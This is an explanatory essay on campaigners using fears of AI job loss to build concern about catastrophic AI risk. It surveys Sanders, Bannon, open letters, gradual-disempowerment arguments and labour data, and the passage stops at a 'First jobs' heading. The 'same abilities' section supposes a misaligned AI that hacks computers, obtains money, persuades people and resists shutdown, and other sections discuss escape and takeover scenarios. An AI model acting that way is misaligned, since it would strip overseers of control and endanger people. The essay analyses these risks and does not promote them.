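# Using job loss to build public concern about catastrophic AI risk

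## What does it mean to use job loss as a bridge to catastrophic AI risk?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction, either because people misuse a system or because of what the system itself does. Some people who campaign against this risk make a direct appeal, which means they open with catastrophe itself. Others open with layoffs, falling wages or the prospect that machines will leave people with nothing useful to do. They are using a job-loss frame, where a frame is the side of a subject that a speaker chooses to present. The frame serves as a bridge if they intend it to lead the audience to worry about catastrophe or to support policies against it.

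Using job loss as a bridge to catastrophic risk is fairly new to people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. According to *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026), they focused on extinction for years and left employment to others. When its writer mentioned an interest in AI's effects on labour to some of them in early 2025, the reply was, "I don't worry much about short-term harms." By April 2026, some of the same organisations were looking for unlikely allies in a fight to pause AI development.

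### One appeal, sentence by sentence

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wrote a clear example for the Wall Street Journal in the spring of 2026, *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*. The line under the headline summarizes his argument that AI "kills jobs, equality, connection, democracy and maybe the human race." The list starts with job loss, stated as fact, and ends with extinction, the only item qualified by "maybe".

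The article begins with polls on public unease about AI, then names some of the billionaires investing in it, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Larry Ellison, who in Sanders's account want to increase their own wealth and power. Sanders then asks six questions that each begin "How can we rush forward when". In the first, he writes that AI "could displace tens of millions of workers". (Displacement means losing work to a machine, whether through a layoff or because nobody gets hired.) He next cites two industry figures: Musk, who has said that AI and robots "will replace all jobs", and Bill Gates, who has said humans won't be needed "for most things". He then asks how people will earn a living and support their families if machines can do most economically valuable work better than they can.

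That "if" could just as well introduce an argument about losing control, since the extinction warnings are also about machines that outperform people at nearly everything. But Sanders treats it only as a question about income, then moves on to teenagers who befriend chatbots, surveillance, deepfakes and electricity bills. Before reaching the sixth question, a reader has had five chances to conclude that we can't rush forward.

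The sixth is catastrophic risk itself. Sanders writes that leading scientists warn of "an existential risk to the human race". Existential risk is the field's usual term for threats to humanity's survival or its whole future. He cited billionaires on job losses, but on extinction he cites two prominent AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who sees a real chance that AI could wipe out humanity, and Yoshua Bengio, who says "we're playing with fire". He also cites a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, and mentions Musk again, this time among the experts who signed it.

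Sanders never explains how one danger would produce the other. He links them by repeating a phrase and by blaming both on the people he calls "AI oligarchs". As a remedy, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress puts strong national safeguards in place. He says the delay would give time to make AI safe, protect privacy and democracy, and spread the economic gains.

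Specialists in catastrophic risk more often want rules on models than on data centers, especially rules on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. One way to identify those models in law is a compute threshold, which places extra duties on developers when the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model exceeds a set limit, for instance 10^26. Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get official permission before training or releasing certain models. Neither rule is about employment on its face, so someone who becomes concerned about catastrophic risk because of a lost job may end up supporting a policy written for another purpose.

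### Three uses of the frame

People who defend or attack this approach often mean different things by it, because the same speech about jobs can serve at least three purposes.

Job loss can be an opening topic. Campaigners use it this way because catastrophic AI risk has low salience, meaning it ranks low among the problems people think about unprompted and vote on. Someone may tell a pollster that extinction is a serious worry and then not think of it again for a year, but think about work every day. So the campaigner begins with work and hopes the listener will finish the conversation afraid of catastrophic risk. This use succeeds only if the listener's beliefs change.

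Job loss can also bring people into a coalition without anyone having to change their mind. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more advanced AI, recruits this way. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the group is open to anyone worried about AI for any reason, provided they accept its proposed solutions. An illustrator who fears for her income and a researcher who fears extinction can sign the same petition without changing their beliefs, as long as both support its demand.

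Using job loss as a source of mass pressure requires even less agreement. The aim is to mobilise people to sign, write, vote or protest, rather than to change their opinions. If enough people who are angry about losing work act on that anger, politicians may restrain AI companies, whatever those people think about machines taking over. In a 2025 report quoted by Transformer, Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, argued more broadly that social movements could put "the necessary pressure on tech companies and policy makers". But angry people act on their own grievances, such as a data centre behind a school, and these may not be what safety campaigners had in mind.

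These uses have to be judged by different evidence. If an experiment found that warnings about jobs didn't make anyone more afraid of extinction, that would count against using job loss as an opening topic, but not against using it to build a coalition, because the coalition's members don't need to share that fear.

### What the open letters asked

People linked job loss to catastrophic AI risk before the current populist anger at AI began. On 22 March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the letter that Sanders cited three years later. Its signatories called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

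The letter makes its case through four questions, in an order much like the one Sanders later used. The signatories first ask whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda. Then they ask, "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" The third question is about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and the last is about losing control of civilisation. The jobs question is an odd one to put to a worker, because it doesn't mention wages or layoffs and the word "fulfilling" suggests people who like what they do. Its place in the sequence matters more. Employees can become obsolete or be replaced, and in the next question the signatories apply those words to the whole species.

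They follow the questions with a sentence that populists of both parties could have written: "Such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." After that, they say little about jobs. Whether the pause covers a system depends on how powerful it is, and they return to the economy only in the last of their proposed reforms, which says society will need well-resourced institutions to handle "dramatic economic and political disruptions."

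The Future of Life Institute's next major letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025, was shorter and gave work a more prominent place. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its introductory paragraph lists concerns about such a system, ranging from "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" to "even potential human extinction". The institute's press release likewise described concerns "beginning with economic displacement". Obsolescence is a much bigger claim than displacement, because it means that workers who lose their jobs have no others to find.

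Yet jobs are not part of the demand itself. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Someone who signed out of fear for their livelihood was therefore relying on the need for public buy-in to protect it. If both conditions were met, the prohibition would end, even for a system that could do every job.

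The reasons given for the ban were only loosely tied to it, which suited a coalition. Bloomberg Government, in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Hinton and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, among the supporters. The Future of Life Institute also named the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, a senior official under Democratic presidents. In March 2026 the institute went further with its Pro-Human AI Declaration. The declaration opens with a choice between two futures, and in the bad one companies "replace humans in ever more roles". Labour unions and a conservative think tank signed it. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, that no other issue had Bannon, Beck, Sanders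 and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper noted that these new allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

### Sanders and Bannon

Sanders had raised the subject of extinction before he wrote for the Wall Street Journal. His December 2025 Guardian article, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, began with changes to the economy, politics, warfare and family life, then added a "very real fear" that a superintelligent AI could replace humans in controlling the planet. He ended by recalling HAL, the computer that turns on its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and asking how to stop "that extraordinary threat". On CNN later that month, he again began with workers, then discussed young people's emotional dependence on AI and the possibility that machines will surpass human intelligence, The Washington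 Times (2025) reported.

So the order was already in place when Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in February 2026. They wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarizes their position. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the meeting took place at its Berkeley offices, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies* in Transformer. MIRI (2026) described the meeting as a briefing on the dangers of superintelligent AI that also involved other researchers. The video Sanders released afterwards also features Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic and founded the nonprofit Palisade Research.

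Accounts differ on how far the video spread. MIRI wrote that a two-minute excerpt went viral on Twitter. *yams's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the early rate at about 200,000 views an hour but added that it fell steeply and that the clip didn't seem to have "really broken containment", meaning that it had mostly reached people who already followed the subject. Sanders also kept raising his older themes. Speaking at Stanford the same month, he concentrated on the labour force and on people's ability to relate to one another, according to *‘Slow this thing down’*, a Guardian report that his Senate office republished.

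The last step became more prominent over the following months. When Sanders launched the data-centre bill on 25 March, he said AI would affect the economy, democracy, privacy, people's emotional lives and "even our very survival", as Understanding AI reported in *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. He then discussed existential risk at length. Ocasio-Cortez launched the bill with him but did not extend her argument to existential risk. Transformer observed in *AI populism's safety problem* that she used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs.

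How far Sanders moved from job loss to catastrophic risk depended on his audience. Appearing with union leaders in April, he said that the richest people on Earth want to "replace human workers", as Axios reported in *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he compared the industry's promises with those that corporate America made in the 1990s for the NAFTA trade deal, which he blames for closing thousands of factories. But he also convened American and Chinese computer scientists for a panel on the extinction threat alone. There he complained of "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*.

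Sanders kept the same villain as he began to warn about a new danger. Hayward (2026), in *Bernie Sanders, America’s unlikely AI oracle*, noticed that he had moved from attacking "oligarchs" to attacking "AI oligarchs", which let him adapt a message he had delivered for decades. On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gave its purpose as stopping AI oligarchs "from building machines humans cannot control", with no mention of jobs in that statement of purpose. Other statements also appealed directly to the danger of losing control. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), quoted his call for "an immediate PAUSE on advanced AI development", which he justified by the companies' own admissions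 that they were losing control. In a letter to AI companies, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described a technology that nobody can "fully understand, predict or control", almost the same phrase as in the 2023 letter.

Bannon approached the issue from the other side of American politics. On his programme *War Room* on 6 November 2025, he mocked AI executives as "boy geniuses" who had never accomplished anything, and said of them, "These people are out of control" (Media Matters transcript, *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector*, 2025). AlterNet's *Bannon warns Trump is walking into trap* reports that around the same time he was warning the White House that a "technocratic elite" threatened the jobs of much of Trump's base, and that the "broligarchs" in fact "unite the populist left and right".

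In May 2026 Bannon shifted his focus from job loss to catastrophic risk. He and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter from Humans First, a conservative group, urging the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Bannon had spent more than a year warning his audience about what Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), called "job devastation", and he told the outlet that the letter "takes us next level". Axios quoted the letter's warnings about bioweapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets. The letter's demand for "government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems" amounts to licensing, though it doesn't use the word. The group's slogan still alludes to work, saying that technology should serve humans and "not replace them".

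Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at a Future of Life Institute conference in Washington on 15 September 2026. Sanders warned that AI could "escape human control with potentially catastrophic consequences", and Bannon praised him for "a great job of summarizing the risk", as Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) reported in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*. Both attacked the billionaires. The job-loss frame may have helped bring them together, but it had not led them to agree on policy. Sanders wanted Congress to legislate, while Bannon thought legislation would take too long and wanted Trump to act by executive order. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, judged their policy proposals to be far apart.

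### Who favours the approach

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, argues from its own research that the public cares more about job losses and damage to human relationships than about extinction, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. That argument supports using jobs as an opening topic.

John Sherman reasons in a similar way. He worked in television and video for decades, took up the cause after reading a 2023 article by Yudkowsky, and now runs the AI Risk Network and a nonprofit, GuardRail Now. He told Transformer that extinction is his main concern, but "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination." He says people in AI safety who refuse to do this are stuck. His interviewer imagines a family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a data centre is going up behind the school, and a daughter at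 college talks about dropping out to work in construction. Sherman argues that campaigners should run towards people who worry about their children, about data centres, about "the whole thing, all of it". His metaphor implies that the goal is still concern about extinction, which a listener who worries only about jobs has not reached. Elsewhere in the interview, though, Sherman seems to ask for less. He says the task is more to persuade people "that they can make a difference" than to persuade them that superintelligence is bad, which is closer to mobilisation.

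Alex McCoy, who heads the left-wing coalition work of Humans First, instead treats fear of job loss and fear of extinction as responses to the same problem. He told Transformer that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are "symptoms", and that the disease is an "unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" who are gathering enormous power. On this view, a worker at a protest about jobs doesn't need to be led on to a different concern. McCoy says that talk of extinction among wealthy technologists won't bring hundreds of people onto the street and that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money, so the safety movement needs allies who have power of their own. He doesn't think those allies dismiss the larger danger. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he says, referring to the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films. The commentator Anton Leicht,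 by contrast, expects a movement built this way to drop extinction from its demands.

Other campaigners prefer to raise catastrophic risk directly. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, has worked with online creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Ladish tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die."

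## Is there a real connection between losing jobs and losing control of AI?

Campaigners link layoffs to Ladish's "we might all die" in several ways, often in the same speech. They may say that the same machines would cause both, that job loss leads step by step to people losing control, or that mass unemployment would make other dangers worse. These claims depend on different assumptions, so a listener could accept one and reject the rest.

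### The same abilities

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built job replacement into its stated goal. Its 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system that passed every university exam but couldn't replace most workers wouldn't qualify. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online reported that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year put less weight on AGI and more on AI as a tool already changing work and education. But in *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI still describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

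Job loss and loss of control would have a common cause, because the abilities that would let AI replace a workforce are largely the ones that would make it dangerous. Employers pay people to write software, find security holes, negotiate, raise money, run companies and do AI research. Suppose a system does most of this better than people and needs little supervision. If it pursued aims its developers never intended, it could use the same skills to break into computers, obtain money, persuade people to help it and resist being shut down. People could also misuse these abilities, since a system that can do a virologist's job can do it for whoever has access.

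An AI with this ability won't necessarily cause loss of control or job loss, though. If developers succeed in aligning it, which means getting it to pursue what they intend, it could put millions out of work while remaining under control. Job loss also depends on whether employers use it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes AI that would outdo people at all paid work and would, "if implemented, fully automate human labor". A dangerous system can exist before any employer has bought it.

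Economists think AI could become very capable without causing much unemployment. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to assume rapid AI progress, they still forecast unemployment of only 6% in both 2030 and 2050. Andy Hall, a political scientist who describes the survey in Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), adds that they disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about whether AI would improve.

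AI can also cause job losses without having the abilities that would make it catastrophic. Software that answers customers' calls, for example, can displace many people without being able to plan, hack or do research. The common cause therefore links catastrophe to AI that can do nearly all work, and a particular layoff is weak evidence that such AI is near. The two harms are also separate policy problems despite their common cause, since compensating everyone who lost a job would not make AI systems safer.

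### From lost wages to lost influence

Other writers treat job loss as one cause of losing control of AI. The best-known example is *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. It describes people gradually losing influence over the economy and the state as AI replaces their labour, without any single moment when machines seize power.

In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* (2025), Jess Whittlestone, who works on AI policy, sets out how job loss could lead to loss of control. In her account, AI systems become able to do most cognitive tasks more efficiently than people. Earlier machines moved workers into different kinds of work, but AI could shrink the role of human labour altogether. People who contribute little to an economy have little power to direct it, so AI systems would come to "command a growing share of economic resources" and make more of the decisions.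 Eventually the economy might be so geared to AI activities that it no longer maintained the infrastructure and supply chains people need to survive.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. Its flowchart runs from widespread use of AI to displacement to people being unable to afford basic necessities. The paper places much of the remedy late in that sequence, in how societies adopt AI and meet people's needs.

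Kulveit and colleagues expect similar losses in culture and politics. In the philosopher Petr Jedlička's summary, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), AI-generated material transforms culture, and the state becomes an effective AI-run bureaucracy without democratic participation. Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. People with little income have less power to make the state change the economic rules, and if they get their ideas from AI, they may not want to change them.

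Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine explain why a state might let this happen in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Drago told the Limitless Podcast that they use OpenAI's definition of AGI, which he takes to mean the ability to automate most or all human labour. They start from the claim that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits, and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. A government that relies on taxes gains from schools, roads and fair courts because these make its citizens more productive, and technology companies do their engineers' laundry for much the same reason.

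Labour-replacing AI would take away governments' economic motive to spend on their citizens. Governments would raise money from AI companies, as oil states do from oil, and spending on citizens would no longer pay for itself. In Drago and Laine's example, parents may still want human teachers, but the state would no longer have an economic incentive to fund the schools. A government that taxed AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might also fall behind rival states that didn't.

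They suggest tracking the curse by where governments get their revenue. The more a state's sources of revenue resemble an oil producer's, the stronger the curse has become. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country (the OECD is a club of mostly rich democracies). Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

The comparison with oil offers mixed evidence for the argument. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 between 1995 and 2014. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the Gulf monarchies' generosity to credible threats of revolt. Norway had a stable democracy and a bureaucracy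 with little corruption before it found oil, and now has a wealth fund worth more than $300,000 per person.

So a state can treat its people well without needing their labour. Drago and Laine reply that AI would be worse than oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its oil may run out. AI could replace those officials and soldiers, detect plots early and provide drones that make an armed uprising hopeless. They conclude that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse.

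Whittlestone wonders whether job loss and extinction are as separate as they sound. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Sam Altman that Altman had called superhuman intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then added, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs." People on Twitter mocked Blumenthal. Whittlestone agrees that Altman meant extinction, but she writes that if AI does almost all work, people might have "very little control over the resources we need to survive".

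She acknowledges that this argument assumes AI will become better than people at most cognitive tasks, most valuable work will be automated, and people will fail to keep high-level control of the AI systems in the economy. She considers these assumptions debatable but reasonable. Her argument also changes the purpose of jobs policy, because a basic income would replace lost wages but not the power that came with them. She suggests asking whether humanity should keep certain jobs, such as those in politics or infrastructure, to preserve that power, even if the people who hold them would be fine without the work.

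### Could people keep power without wages?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who has studied AI-enabled coups, thinks the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment* is unconvincing as it stands. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he grants that human wages would disappear but argues that humans would still own the companies and machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to those owners. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to people.

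Davidson expects power to become highly concentrated among a few people, which worries him. But he doesn't see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose control too, unless the AI was misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers hadn't intended. With truthful AI advisers, he thinks, these leaders would know what was coming and could coordinate to stop it. He guesses that all of humanity losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

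This should reassure shareholders more than workers. Everyone is born with a brain to work with, but relatively few people own much capital, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that ownership of AI services is even more concentrated. Wages also protect people when other things go wrong, since someone who loses their savings today can go back to work. Without wages, people would depend entirely on the state to enforce property rights and pay benefits.

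Even the owners might not be safe. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compared them to kings who owned everything on paper and ended up as figureheads. He imagines a "small rump of legacy humans" with legal title to an economy hundreds or thousands of times bigger than today's, in which they produce and decide nothing. He isn't sure their property rights would hold, though he calls losing them "definitely not a foregone conclusion", partly because keeping humans alive would be so cheap. The comparison is imperfect because Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded by their opponents, which looks more like a sudden takeover than a gradual one.

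Votes and law also give people influence that doesn't depend on having a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026) states, "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* predicts that electoral competition will push American politicians to share whatever wealth AI creates, if basic democratic institutions survive. Its writer is much less confident about the global poor, most of whom can't vote in the countries that would collect the money.

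In *AI & Jobs: Leverage without Labor*, Leicht takes a position between the view that welfare and democracy exist only because workers can strike or revolt and the view that a rich enough society would share its wealth anyway. He expects institutions to keep working for some time after full automation, out of habit and shared values, and then to decay. The few people who still mattered economically would stop identifying with everyone else and begin to question why they were paying for them, and by then a strike would be useless. He cites the American cuts to foreign aid as evidence that even small, effective payments are vulnerable when the recipients have no leverage.

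Jedlička instead objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that would slow the decline, as though people would not organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and many of the people AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise than the weavers were.

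The early steps in the argument from job loss to loss of control are more convincing than the last. People who lose their wages probably do lose bargaining power, and votes and shares may only slow the process. But for humanity as a whole to lose control, something else has to go wrong, such as AI being misaligned or its owners handing over decisions they can't take back. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho calls the pressing problem "Humans vs Humans in the wake of AI". In his account, AI ends elites' dependence on everyone else, and most of humanity could be impoverished or even exterminated while AI did exactly what its owners wanted. He treats this as an unlikely but extreme outcome. Because the people in control would cause this catastrophe, a campaigner who describes it gives listeners a reason to share Sanders's fear of oligarchs,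 but still needs a separate argument about machines that nobody controls.

### Unrest, authoritarians and misuse

Unemployment might also worsen dangers it doesn't create. Hall opens his essay with Franklin Roosevelt's remark that hungry people without jobs are "the stuff of which dictatorships are made".

Researchers have found evidence for a milder version of this. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that Europeans more exposed to automation tended to support radical-right parties more, after accounting for nativism and the effects of globalisation. PRI's *Italian Job Part II* (2022) puts the effect at 2.8 percentage points in the probability of voting for such a party. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* also reports a positive association for occupations exposed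 to AI, using survey data from 26 European countries, though this doesn't show that AI changed anyone's vote.

Expecting job loss may be enough to change people's attitudes toward democracy. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* reports that, in a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who saw AI as replacing jobs rather than creating them were less satisfied with democracy. The researchers then ran experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. People who were told that AI replaces jobs expressed less trust in democratic institutions, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. If that result holds, a campaign that leads with job loss could also reduce this trust. The researchers think reminding people that AI's future isn't fixed can counteract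 the effect.

These effects alone are far from catastrophic. Votes for radical-right parties need not lead to dictatorship, and a dictatorship can keep control of its AI. For job loss to lead to catastrophe, there would have to be a further step, such as a government becoming too distracted or too hostile to regulation to enforce safety rules, or rushing to deploy AI against its own citizens.

The idea that unemployed experts would turn to misusing AI is less well supported. It isn't absurd, since a laid-off chemist or programmer has skills, free time and perhaps a grudge. But Jedlička's examples of resistance are hunger strikes, union bargaining and attempts to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data, all by people who wanted to stop or restrain AI. Very few people who lose a job go on to want mass death, so the danger would come from those few.

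Unrest could also lower the risk. Jedlička thinks social conflict may redirect or even reverse the spread of AI, and Sterri and Skjelbred argue that mass unemployment could lead to a ban on advanced AI. Anyone who calls unemployment a risk multiplier therefore assumes that the harm from unrest would outweigh the restraint it put on AI companies.

### One without the other

Job loss and catastrophe can each happen alone. The table gives a case for every combination.

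| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Large job loss | AI agents take over most office work and do what their owners ask. The economy booms while unemployment soars, and voters fight over who gets the money. | Employers hand nearly all work to AI, then most decisions. People lose the income and influence they would need to reverse it. |
| Little or no job loss | Programmers become managers of AI agents. Software gets cheaper, customers order more of it, and employment holds up. | An AI company uses a new model only inside its own laboratory, for research. The model escapes human control before any other employer has used it. |

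Hall calls a boom with mass unemployment "jobless prosperity", a scenario close to what AI companies predict. He cites a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Hall's closest historical parallel is the Industrial Revolution, when the political adjustment took most of a century. He guesses that a serious backlash would begin once unemployment had risen two percentage points and the public blamed AI, though he admits the number is arbitrary. In this scenario, millions of people could suffer badly without anyone losing control of an AI system.

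The laboratory case is more awkward for campaigners because companies use and test models before they sell them, so the most capable model in the world may have no customers yet. An executive or official with access to it could also use it to seize power, even if the model never escaped. Employment figures could look normal the day before a takeover, so someone who had learned to judge the danger by the job market would get no warning. Davidson observes that by the time a takeover by AI or an AI-enabled coup becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, whereas gradual disempowerment would give people time to study the problem and react.

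Even if severe displacement does come, its timing is a problem. Leicht wrote in *AI & Jobs: Two Phases Of Automation* (July 2025) that "AI labor impacts will look normal before they look existential." He uses "existential" to mean that large numbers of people would no longer have an economic role, not that humanity would go extinct. He expects a first phase in which AI outperforms people at some tasks but people must still do others. In that phase, some workers lose out, but cheaper services attract more demand, work that only humans can do becomes better paid, and new occupations appear.

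The later phase begins when AI agents become autonomous enough to leave people no tasks within a field, and general enough to leave them too few other fields to move to. People might still find work where AI's advantage over them was smallest. But agents would keep getting cheaper, which could push wages below what people can live on.

Leicht puts the gap between the phases at perhaps five years. He bases this on the difficulty of training AI for vague, hard-to-measure work, on obstacles in the physical world and on political backlash, and he assumes that capabilities won't improve fast enough to blur the phases together. In *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Cheng and Schaal also expect several waves of labour effects. During the early years, people who had warned of mass displacement would look wrong, whether or not they were, and policymakers would stop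 listening just as the warnings became urgent. Leicht advises telling people about the sequence from the start. If a campaigner has tied extinction to unemployment, a few years of healthy job figures would discredit both warnings, even though a laboratory accident could happen in any of those years.

The strongest argument connecting job loss to loss of control therefore starts from what AI companies are trying to build. A campaigner can truthfully say that the companies want machines that can do almost any job, and that such machines could be very hard to control if their goals went wrong. Sanders's question about machines that outperform workers came close to this argument. A campaigner can also say that people without wages will struggle to make governments and companies listen, as long as it's clear that this leads more directly to rule by a few owners than to extinction. The connection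 through unrest is too uncertain to support an argument about human survival. This year's layoffs, even those caused by AI, are poor evidence of how close anyone is to losing control of it.

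## How much job loss has AI caused so far?

AI has probably made it harder for some young Americans to get a first office job, but it has not caused mass unemployment. The numbers campaigners quote are much larger, mainly because they are forecasts.

### Two well-known forecasts

In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published on 28 May, Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. Axios published no model or calculation with the forecast, so readers can't check how he arrived at the job-loss and unemployment figures. The article suggests that employers might first stop creating new jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace their remaining staff with AI agents.

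Amodei's position has shifted since then, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, people fill their time with the other 10% and get far more done. By June he was again warning that AI might inherently cause lasting job loss.

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) gives the bigger number, estimating that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs over ten years, well over half of the total. The report is by the minority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee, led by Sanders, the committee's senior minority member.

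The staff started from O*NET, a government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. It had detailed task lists for 774 occupations, with 15,638 tasks in all. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rate whether machines could take over each task within ten years, choosing from no, yes with a human involved, partly, or fully. The staff combined these ratings into a score for each occupation, giving core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results. The calculation put displacement at 89% for fast-food and counter workers, 64% for accountants and 47% for truck drivers.

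The estimate's weakest step is inferring how many workers would lose their jobs from how many tasks software could do. An accounting firm that hands most of its routine work to software might dismiss most of its accountants, or it might keep them and take on more clients. Fast Company (2025) objected that a task filling only 10% of someone's time may be hard to automate and so save the whole job, and that the estimate leaves out new kinds of work. GPT-4.1 is also no special authority on what machines will do in 2035, and the staff asked it what would be possible, not what employers would find worth paying for.

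The staff acknowledge that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and call their result "one potential future" in which corporations push automation aggressively. Their estimate covers robots and other machines as well as AI. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office mentioned only AI in the headline of its press release, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*.

### Unemployment

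US unemployment was 4% in November 2026. It would have to reach 10% by May 2030 to enter Amodei's range. Lichtenberg reported that Amodei's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, doesn't expect a noticeable rise by mid-2027, "at least not because of AI".

U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and revised figures took another 78,000 jobs off the totals for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate still fell from 4.1%, because it counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reported that the labour force shrank by 178,000 and that the participation rate, the share of people aged 16 and over who are working or looking for work, slipped to 61.8%.

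The unemployment rate can miss displacement. An office worker who loses her job to software isn't counted as unemployed if she retires early or starts driving a taxi. The economists who forecast only 6% unemployment under rapid AI progress seem to expect something like this. Hall notes in Free Systems that their forecasts of the labour force participation rate in 2050 ranged from roughly 45% to 65%, so some of them expect a great many people to be outside the labour force and missing from the unemployment rate.

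Blaming AI for every weak jobs report would be just as wrong. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. Net immigration is also close to zero, so the economy needs fewer new jobs than it used to. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough, by most estimates, to keep unemployment from rising.

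### First jobs

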